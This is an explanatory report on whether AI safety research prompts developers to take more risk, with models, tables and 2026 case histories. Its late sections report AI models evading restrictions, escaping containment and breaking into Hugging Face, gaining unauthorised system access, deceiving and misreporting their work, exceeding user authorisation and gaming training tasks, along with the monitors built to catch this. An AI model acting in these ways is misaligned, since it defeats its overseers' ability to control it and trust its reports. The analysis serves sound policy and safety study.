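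In 2008 Sinn also suggested taxing what fuel owners earn on their financial investments. If an owner can keep only 2.1 percent interest instead of 3, oil in the ground becomes a better investment by comparison. In the earlier fixed-stock example with the more expensive backstop, this would reduce initial extraction from 2.27 units a year to about 1.74. Owners could avoid the tax by moving their money to a country that doesn't charge it, so the plan needs tax havens to cooperate. The example leaves out investment in long-lived oil wells, which lower returns elsewhere would make more attractive.

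### Subsidies first and a carbon price later

Politicians often hope that subsidies will make it easier to introduce a carbon price later. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) test this idea with GCAM-USA, a model of the American energy system that covers all 50 states to 2050. They compare subsidies alone, a carbon price alone, and subsidies followed by a carbon price. According to a university news release (Clark, *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*), the carbon price starts after 10 or 20 years in the combined scenarios, and the team also simulated subsidies that stop and restart.

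Subsidies alone speed up the spread of clean technology but don't reduce future emissions dramatically. A strategy that starts with subsidies still needs a carbon price later, and that price must be similar to the one in a strategy that starts with a carbon price if both are to reach the same long-term cuts. In the cap example, by contrast, clean technology lowered the permit price a great deal. One plausible reason is that subsidies mostly help with emissions that are already cheap to avoid, such as those from power stations, while the hardest remaining cuts determine how high the carbon price has to be.

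The more detailed figures come from a news account, ScienceBlog's *The Climate Policy Trap*. Emissions fall 32 percent by 2030 with steady subsidies and 24 percent with subsidies that stop and restart. If the government waits 20 years to introduce a carbon price, the price in 2050 has to be 40 percent higher than if it had started with one, or 67 percent higher with unreliable subsidies.

In some of the simulations, coal use was higher with subsidies alone than with a carbon price. This is not evidence that subsidies backfired by increasing coal use, since it might have been even higher with no policy. The results do agree with the earlier comparison, in which the best tax on fossil energy cut emissions far more than the best subsidy.

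The two news accounts differ on what produces the 80 percent cut by 2050. Clark credits consistent incentives, while ScienceBlog reports that only simulations with both lasting subsidies and a later carbon price achieve it. ScienceBlog's account fits better with the finding of Luo and colleagues that subsidies alone don't cut emissions dramatically. They compare strategies that reach the same long-term cut, so they probably set the 80 percent as a target and used the model to calculate the carbon price needed to meet it.

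The model can't show whether subsidies make voters more willing to accept a carbon price. They might, by creating companies and jobs that depend on clean energy. But in the United States those companies could not save many of their tax credits in 2025, and David Victor, one of the researchers, told Clark that he thought the government at the time was unlikely to penalize large emitters.

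## How AI safety research could lead developers to take more risk

Some people who work on AI safety worry that their research will lead developers to take more risk, much as people tend to drive more when their cars use less fuel. Research that makes AI systems less likely to fail lets a developer build or release a more capable system at the same risk as before. If developers do this, the public may end up no safer, or even less safe.

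Safety research here means work that makes accidents or misuse less likely for a system of a given capability, which is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. Deployment means releasing a system to customers or relying on it inside the company that built it. Much safety research concerns alignment, which *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended.

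Alignment also makes AI easier to sell, which could speed up development even if developers ignored risk. The separate worry about risk-taking is that developers who pay attention to risk will push development further because research has reduced the risk.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety improvement by behaving more riskily, which offsets some, all or more than all of the improvement. The best-known example involves car safety rules in the United States. In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

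Engineering studies implied that 20 percent more people would die on the roads each year without the safety devices required in cars. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that virtually all of this benefit had been lost, because some people would have bought safer cars without the rules and drivers took more risks once their cars protected them better. His data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

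Later researchers mostly found a much smaller response. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed to studies in which seat belts and the required designs substantially reduced deaths inside cars. Peltzman had instead compared national trends in road deaths with economic and other trends, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes in those years. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) also used data over time and found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the devices was far larger.

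Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) compared seat belt use across all American states. Greater use reduced total road deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and the study found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that a 2023 reassessment by Anderson and colleagues reached a similar result. The reassessment linked laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars.

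Risk compensation among ordinary drivers, then, is probably partial at most. But an AI developer may have much more to gain from a more capable system than a driver has from going faster.

### A developer deciding how far to go

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, uses a simple model to show when safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. A single developer deploys an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The model has three quantities:

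- C is capability, which includes how widely the developer deploys the system. At zero, the system carries no risk.
- S is the amount of safety work, all of it by people outside the company.
- k is the value the developer places on life without AI, on a scale where the catastrophe counts as zero.

The developer wants to maximise its expected payoff:

expected payoff = chance of survival × (C + k)

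chance of survival = e^(−C ÷ S)

Here e is a constant of about 2.718. If C equals S, the chance of survival is 37 percent. Doubling S lets the developer double C without changing that chance, so safety work in effect reduces the risk that comes with a given level of capability.

More capability is worth having as long as it raises the payoff by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance of survival. A small increase in C raises the payoff in proportion to 1 ÷ (C + k) and lowers the chance of survival in proportion to 1 ÷ S. The two are equal when

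C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, even the first step is too dangerous and the developer stays at zero. The table uses k = 1. The last two columns add a rule that C may not exceed 1.

| S | C chosen | Chance of survival | Developer's expected payoff | Survival if C is at most 1 | Payoff if C is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 | 61% | 1.21 |
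| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 | 78% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.07 | 90% | 1.81 |

Without the ceiling, each addition to safety work makes survival less likely. Raising S from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent if the developer kept C the same. Instead, the developer triples C, and the chance falls to 47 percent. Measured the same way as energy rebound, this is a rebound of 178 percent.

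When S doubles, C triples because of k. Doubling S halves the percentage by which each step in capability lowers the chance of survival, so the developer keeps raising C until the percentage gain from each step has halved too. That happens when C + k has doubled, from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C rises from 1 to 3.

If k is zero, meaning that the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, C rises in proportion to S and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. Safety work makes survival more likely only if k is negative. Trammell thinks k is usually positive, so without a ceiling his model normally predicts that safety work makes survival less likely.

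### Why a ceiling reverses the effect

With the ceiling, the developer reaches a C of 1 when S is 2. It would like to raise C further but can't, so all later safety work raises the chance of survival, first to 78 percent and then to 90 percent.

The ceiling doesn't prevent the first drop, from 100 to 61 percent, because that happens when the developer goes from taking no risk to building as much as the rule allows. Even with an S of 10, survival is less likely than it was before safety work made the system worth deploying. A lower ceiling would make the drop smaller.

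If the law required a 90 percent chance of survival instead of limiting C, the developer could choose a C of about 0.2 when S is 2 and about 1.05 when S is 10. Safety work would then make AI more capable but no safer, much as clean technology under a fixed emissions cap makes permits cheaper without reducing emissions.

Ceilings can also arise without a law, when extra capability stops being worth much. Trammell's example is aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do today. Early safety improvements therefore increased the total number of crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Real limits are rarely as abrupt as the one in the table, though, and airlines may still fly a little more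 when flying gets safer.

Trammell suggests heroin as the opposite case. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away. If it became as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use it that it would kill more people than alcohol does now.

Whether AI is more like flying or heroin depends on how much safety concerns are holding developers back. A developer that would go at full speed whatever the risk can't respond to safety work by taking more risk, so the work makes its systems safer. In May 2024 Trammell thought safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much. He expected this to change if AI systems came to offer enormous benefits alongside large risks.

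Some research can act like a ceiling. Suppose a new technique makes systems with a C of up to 1 safer, but doesn't work on more capable ones. When S is 2, it might raise the chance of survival at a C of 1 from 61 to 78 percent. The developer's expected payoff at that level would rise to 1.56, while any more capable system would still yield less than 1.21, so the developer would have no reason to go further. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, work that protects the systems developers were going to deploy anyway. But the technique would offer no protection if a developer later built a more capable system for some other reason.

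### Costs that fall on other people

The developer's expected payoff rises in every row of the table, even as survival becomes less likely. The payoff can't fall, because a developer with safer technology could always leave C unchanged and face less risk. If the developer takes more risk instead, it must prefer the result.

If the developer's payoff included everyone's gains and losses, safety research would benefit people even when it made a catastrophe more likely. They would be accepting more risk in exchange for something they valued more, like a family that insulates its house and then heats a cold bedroom. The argument that safety research does harm depends on the developer ignoring costs that fall on others. Pedestrians bore such a cost in Peltzman's study, where they faced more danger while drivers gained protection.

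Suppose people outside the company also value life without AI at 1, but each unit of C is worth only 0.1 to them. Without a ceiling, their expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.67 when S rises from 1 to 2, and to 0.61 when S is 4. When S is 10, it recovers to 0.77, which is still less than they would have without AI. It recovers because the benefits of a much more capable system outweigh the slightly lower chance of survival.

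The people who run an AI company would receive an unusually large share of the profits if all went well, but they would be only a handful of the about eight billion people who would die if humanity went extinct. They therefore have reason to accept a risk that most others would reject, even if they value their own lives as much as anyone does.

### Who acts first

Trammell assumes that outside researchers finish their work before the developer chooses C. If the developer has already committed to a C of 1 when S rises from 2 to 4, the chance of survival rises to 78 percent, with no increase in C to offset the gain.

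In practice, safety improvements come both before and after developers decide how much risk to take. A fix for a system already in use makes that system safer at once. Developers can take a published training method into account when they plan their next system. They usually take a while to do so, and the risk is lower in the meantime. This delay also makes risk compensation hard to detect, because researchers see the benefit before the response.

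The model also assumes that the developer does no safety work itself. A developer with its own safety team might cut the team's budget when outsiders do the same work for free, an effect economists call crowding out. The outside work would then add less to S than it appears to, even if the developer left C unchanged.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can have the reverse effect, increasing how much a reasonable developer is willing to spend on safety. If each improvement in usefulness is worth less than the one before, a developer whose system is already very useful loses little by giving up some usefulness for safety. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system is already very safe has more reason to spend its next dollar on usefulness.

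### Mistaken beliefs about the risk

A developer may misjudge how dangerous its system is. If it always believes S is twice its true value, it chooses a C of 3 when S is 2, and the chance of survival is 22 percent instead of 61 percent. When S rises to 4, it chooses a C of 7, and the chance falls to 17 percent. This developer takes far too much risk by its own standards, but safety work still increases the risk, as before.

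Mistakes about a particular piece of research can matter more. The baseline in the next table is a developer that correctly believes S is 2, chooses a C of 1 and has a 61 percent chance of survival.

| What the research does to S | What the developer believes S is now | C chosen | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it to 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| Raises it to 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 30% |
| Raises it to 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 69% |

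Overrated research is therefore the most dangerous kind in this example, and underrated research makes everyone safer.

Guest and his co-authors describe several ways in which developers might overrate safety work. A system can appear aligned when it isn't. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgements of whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A technique may also work well on today's systems and fail on more capable ones. This is a problem for the kind of research Trammell recommends, since a developer who sees it succeed on current systems could conclude that the next one is safe too.

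A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that the model puts too much weight on preferences, arguing that AI developers and safety researchers want much the same things and mainly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell replied that preferences differ too, but accepted that beliefs could well be the bigger reason for the disagreement. He argued that differing beliefs change little if one side thinks every risk is larger by the same proportion, but matter if the sides disagree about how much additional safety work reduces the risk.

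Some safety research measures risk instead of reducing it, for example by testing whether a system can help someone build a weapon. If a developer learns from such tests that S is 2, when it had believed 4, it cuts C from 3 to 1, and the chance of survival rises from 22 to 61 percent. Risk compensation is much less of a worry with this research, though a test that misses a danger could falsely reassure developers.

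### Competing developers

Most AI developers have rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of companies that compete to build a risky technology. In the model, a company that accepts more risk can expect to build a more capable system, which makes it more likely to beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, uses it to explain how a breakthrough that makes AI much easier to align could leave deployed systems as risky as before.

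A simplified race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two developers compete for a prize of fixed value, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. The winner deploys its system, and the chance of survival follows the same formula as in Trammell's model. The loser gets nothing, and if there is a catastrophe, everyone gets nothing.

Each developer then does best by choosing a C equal to half of S. When S doubles from 2 to 4, both developers raise C from 1 to 2, and the chance of survival stays at 61 percent. The developers don't benefit from the research either, since each still wins half the time and the prize hasn't grown.

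They could do better by agreeing to hold back. With an S of 2, if both chose a C of 0.5 instead of 1, each would still win half the time and the chance of survival would be 78 percent. But each would have a reason to break the agreement, because a slightly more capable system would win more often. Developers in a race might therefore welcome a binding limit that a developer with no rivals would oppose.

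Motor racing provides some evidence. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers, for whom a little more speed can decide a race, became more reckless as their cars became safer. It also finds that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is the complete offset that the simplified race predicts. The estimate is less certain than those for ordinary traffic because Formula One has few drivers. Racing drivers may also enjoy risk more than most company directors do.

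In the safety-performance tradeoff model, once companies reach a level at which more performance is prohibitively expensive, safety improvements reduce risk, even if the companies are competing. Safety research therefore does the most good when companies care little about safety, because they are already at this limit. Companies that care somewhat are further from it, so a small safety improvement may only encourage them to take more risk, and only very large improvements are certain to help.

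The model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement helps researchers push the limit itself outwards. Even companies at the limit would then compensate somewhat.

Trager's group also modelled how competing developers split their spending between safety and performance, when each dollar spent on safety makes them less competitive. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises the model. In the full paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies for the more cautious developers don't reliably make the outcome safer if they are only slightly more cautious than their rivals.

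### How likely is a net increase in risk?

Modeling Cooperation reports that a safety improvement can raise total risk in the safety-performance tradeoff model, but only if the improvement reduces risk at every level of performance and the model uses one particular formula to decide who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions quite restrictive and considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. More often, developers take enough extra risk to offset some or all of the safety gain.

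In Trammell's model without a ceiling, by contrast, a net increase is the normal result. His survival formula satisfies the first assumption, since safety work reduces risk at every positive C. The other difference is probably what happens to a developer that holds back. Trammell's single developer keeps life without AI, which is worth k. A developer with rivals might not, because someone else may deploy a dangerous system anyway. Competition therefore makes holding back less valuable, as a lower k would. In Trammell's model, safety work is completely offset when k is zero but doesn't backfire.

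Competition still makes the world more dangerous, because developers that see no point in holding back already take a lot of risk. Safety work can therefore increase that risk by less.

These results depend heavily on the formula for winning, and nobody knows which formula describes AI. In the simplified race, each developer's chance of winning depended on its share of total capability. Suppose it depends instead on the gap between the two systems, so that a lead of one unit always gives a 73 percent chance of winning. Then both developers keep C at zero while S is below 2, and both choose the highest C they can once S is above 2. A small amount of safety research could move them from no risk to the most risk they can take. A net increase in risk is still less likely than a partial or full offset, but the judgement that it is highly unlikely rests on which assumptions seem realistic, not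 on measurements of how developers behave.

### The dangerous valley

Guest and his co-authors raise a similar concern without equations, in discussing what governments and charities should consider before they fund alignment work. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't deploy it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very well aligned, the developer deploys it and little goes wrong. They call the range between these extremes a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough that deploying it benefits the developer but too dangerous for deployment to benefit society.

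Suppose a developer is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Everyone's payoff is 1 if the system is not deployed and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. If it is deployed without catastrophe, the developer's payoff is 2 and everyone else's is 1.1. The developer deploys if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 50 percent, but others gain only if it is above 91 percent.

| Chance of survival if deployed | Does the developer deploy? | Expected payoff for others |
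|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 1.00 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.66 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.88 |
| 96% | Yes | 1.06 |

Research that raises the chance from 40 to 60 percent harms the public. Further research helps, because the developer will now deploy the system either way. Someone who stopped funding safety research at 60 percent because it had led to deployment would leave the public at the worst point in the table.

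The developer in this example knows the true risk and accepts it. Developers can also take on risk without realizing it. *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay whose author is optimistic about solving alignment, describes an "uncanny valley" in which developers align AI well enough to deploy it but discover rare, very harmful failures too late. The author fears this partial success more than total failure.

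A commenter on the essay thought it plausible that a race would lead developers to deploy even plainly misaligned systems. If so, there is no safe side of the valley to start from. The developer in the table would already deploy at a 40 percent chance, giving others a payoff of 0.44, and research that raised the chance to 60 percent would benefit those others.

The valley can also arise during training, when a sufficiently capable system might already be dangerous. Safety research could therefore lead a developer to start or continue a training run it would otherwise have avoided. Regulators can make the same mistake if they approve a system because it is safer than the last one.

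Guest and his co-authors nevertheless consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect that governments can manage its side effects. They list four ways it could do harm, roughly in order of how much harm they expect, though they don't claim the ranking is rigorous. The dangerous valley is third, after faster progress in capabilities and a false sense of security. The last is that a malicious developer could benefit from a more obedient system.

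Their remedies bring the developer's decision closer to the public interest. One is a windfall clause, under which developers share profits above a very high threshold. If the developer in the example had to share half of its gain, it would deploy only if the chance of survival were above 67 percent. Protecting trained systems from theft and controlling access to very large computing clusters would reduce the number of developers that could deploy a dangerous system on their own.

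They also suggest requiring a licence. If a regulator in the example demanded a 91 percent chance of survival, research that raised the chance from 40 to 60 percent would no longer lead to deployment, and research that raised it to 96 percent would benefit everyone. But the regulator would need a reliable estimate of that chance, and a company seeking a licence would have an incentive to overstate how effective its safety research is.

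## Evidence on whether safety work has widened or sped up AI deployment

No study measures how safety research has affected the pace or spread of AI, because nobody can observe an AI industry that did less of it. Models of risk compensation only describe what developers might do, so the evidence comes from a few cases in which a safety method, or a failed safety test, seems to have changed what a company released or trained.

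### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text doesn't make a language model a good assistant. If someone types a question, the model might continue with five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

In RLHF, developers have a language model write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People have to judge only a sample of answers, and they can reward qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact.

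Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. OpenAI later used it in its products, including ChatGPT, released in November 2022. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that RLHF was crucial to the launch. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite. ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful systems.

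In 2023 Christiano defended his work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF had so far added little to the industry's income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF without him once it became profitable. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

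He also thought that holding the method back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then increased investment faster once they noticed what the models could do. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so an early delay would be worth less than it seemed.

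Christiano's most detailed critic replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. The critic gave RLHF at least half of the credit, because little else seemed to distinguish ChatGPT from OpenAI's earlier models. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, that OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and that most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020.

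Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. The critic put total yearly investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards building very capable systems. If RLHF was responsible for half of this effect, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks on the critic's estimate and by at most two on Christiano's.

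All of these numbers are guesses. The critic was at least as worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which the numbers leave out. More competitors could make AI harder to regulate, although large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### How much of the success was due to RLHF

Comparisons between two similar models that OpenAI released in 2022 offer some evidence on this. OpenAI trained the first on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and the second, released later, with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. The two models may also have learned from different data, so even that difference might not be due to RLHF.

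The other comparison is with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which was aggressive towards some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF. On that assumption, Christiano's critic argued that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained the chatbot badly, and that the chatbot's access to search results gave users more ways to provoke it.

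RLHF could easily prevent many of a chatbot's worst answers while doing little to improve its typical ones. Those worst answers may determine whether a large company can release the chatbot at all, so a safety method can affect deployment much more than it affects the average quality of a system's work.

Even so, a usable assistant reaches the public only if a company decides to release it. Anthropic, a rival developer, had trained a similar assistant before ChatGPT came out and was using it for research without publicity. Part of the effect people attribute to RLHF therefore comes from OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to everyone.

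Christiano argues that others would have adopted RLHF anyway. If so, his work hardly sped up AI, but as another critic pointed out, it also hardly made AI safer. Christiano answered that developing the method earlier still helped because researchers could start sooner on harder problems. But companies could also have the method sooner, so the net effect depends on whether the head start mattered more for researchers or for companies.

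Nielsen concludes from this dispute that alignment techniques will keep speeding up AI, because they make each new system acceptable to customers, governments and the press. He calls such work "market-supplied safety", since companies have a commercial reason to pay for it, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. As an example, he cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking to cause a pandemic.

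Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He is right only if their work sped up AI development, governments and other institutions would have used the extra time from slower development to prepare, and that preparation would have reduced the danger by more than the alignment work did. The history of ChatGPT provides some evidence of faster development but none on the other two points.

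### Safety scores that rise with capability

Companies may also find it easier to justify releasing systems that appear safer than they are. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure anything different from general ability.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used a statistical procedure to weight the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 percent. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

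| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
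| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues report that the capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Comparing the top four with that figure slightly exaggerates how closely they track capability, because any test tends to correlate better with a combined score than with another single test. If the combined score captures 71 percent of the variation, a typical capability test should have a correlation of roughly 84 percent with it. Even by that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability about as strongly as ordinary capability tests do.

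The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject being measured. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of questions correctly with a stated confidence of 90 percent on every answer, while another answers 60 percent correctly with a stated confidence of 60 percent. In both cases, confidence matches accuracy exactly. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 percent between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based only on whether confidence matches accuracy.

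A developer can therefore build a larger model, do no additional safety work and report better safety scores. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting one such result as a safety improvement, although the benchmark's designers had included the questions behind that result only as a check on the other questions.

These correlations are not evidence that safety research has made AI more capable. A larger model stores more facts, so it repeats fewer misconceptions even if nobody has worked on its honesty. To test whether a safety technique also improves capability, researchers would have to measure a model's safety and capability before and after applying it. The study is better evidence for a false sense of security, and for the possibility that money meant for safety pays for general progress. It also identifies problems, such as sycophancy,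 that developers are unlikely to solve just by building more capable models.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods without help. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, so OpenAI had good reason to want its staff to use it. But during limited internal use, it sometimes tried to get around restrictions that had made earlier models stop. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour.

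OpenAI withdrew access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests and trained it to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor and restored limited access.

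In this episode, monitoring first interrupted deployment, and safeguards then allowed it to resume. Whether the safeguards increased risk depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. They put a risky system back into use if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the model switched off, but made its use safer if OpenAI would have kept using it with weaker protection. The second possibility is more plausible because a permanent withdrawal seems unlikely for such a useful model, but OpenAI's account can't settle the question.

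The safeguards also didn't cover everything OpenAI was doing. In July, two of its models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

A failed test had a clearer effect in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety involved a "trade-off". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model gave up less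 readily on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The decision is good evidence that safety tests can delay a release, though OpenAI may not have acted for safety reasons alone. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so the model might have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI had already released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute found more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations. If researchers fix the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, their work will presumably help OpenAI release it or a successor.

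OpenAI also interrupted model development after a model in training bypassed a restriction on 20 September that should have kept it off the internet. Mint reports that a monitor flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI ended the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then stopped training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. Free Press Journal describes a narrower halt, limited to training on tasks that involve external tools. On either account, a safety measure slowed the development of new models, at least temporarily.

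### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused external cybersecurity testing of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier part of their training. It resumed the tests and most of the training after building a program that detects and blocks attempts to escape. At the end of August, some high-risk training was still on hold pending human review or a better version of the program.

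Anthropic had also slowed some work before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training because a model was learning to earn high scores without doing the tasks properly. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

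Some of this may have been worth doing for commercial reasons. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks is also bad at programming, so removing faulty tasks probably improves the product. This makes it hard to treat the April freeze as purely a sacrifice for safety, or to say whether it delayed later models or helped them.

Safeguards also affect who can use Anthropic's models. Anthropic offers customers Claude Fable 5 with programs that block prohibited requests, such as requests for help writing malicious software. Claude Mythos 5 runs without these cybersecurity safeguards, and partners with access to it will face additional precautions that Anthropic is developing. Without a way to block dangerous requests, Anthropic would probably have to restrict its most capable models to fewer people. This is a plausible case of safety work widening deployment, although the programs also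 prevent some of the harm that wider deployment could cause.

Tests can also miss serious problems. In a later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A company that relies on such an audit may take a risk it would otherwise refuse, like the developer in Trammell's model who overrates safety research.

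### The argument that research slows only cautious developers

An argument posted on an online forum in 2026 reaches a pessimistic conclusion by a different route. It claims that strong safety research combined with weak regulation puts more reckless developers in the lead than any other combination, because only cautious developers adopt the additional safeguards. It has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
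2. Cautious developers improve their systems more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious developers adopt more of what safety researchers recommend.

A developer with more capable AI could gain an advantage because investors prefer the leader, or because it can use its AI to help build the next one. But the leading developers had similar capabilities when the argument appeared, despite their different attitudes to safety. Its author accepts this and expects a gap to open later. Copying makes that less likely, since a developer that falls behind can often learn from a rival's published methods.

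The premise the author considers weakest is that cautious developers progress more slowly. Safety tests use computing power, a failed test can mean retraining a model, and a cautious company may lose contracts. The author's example is the US government designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Department of Defense. The pauses in 2026 also show that caution can cause delays. But they happened at two leading companies within weeks of each other, so it's hard to say that they put either far behind.

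OpenAI and Anthropic both took precautions and still had serious incidents, so a cautious leader isn't necessarily safe. Reckless developers are probably more dangerous at a given level of capability, since they test less and protect their systems less carefully.

How unevenly developers adopt safeguards depends on whether the safeguards slow their progress or speed it up. Suppose two developers start with equally capable systems and each improves its system by 5 percent a month. If new safety checks reduce the cautious developer's rate to 4 percent, the reckless developer's system will be 26 percent more capable after two years. If a safety method instead makes AI easier to sell and raises the rate to 6 percent, the reckless developer has good reason to copy it. The two systems then remain equally capable, but after two years both are 26 percent more capable than they would have been without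 the method.

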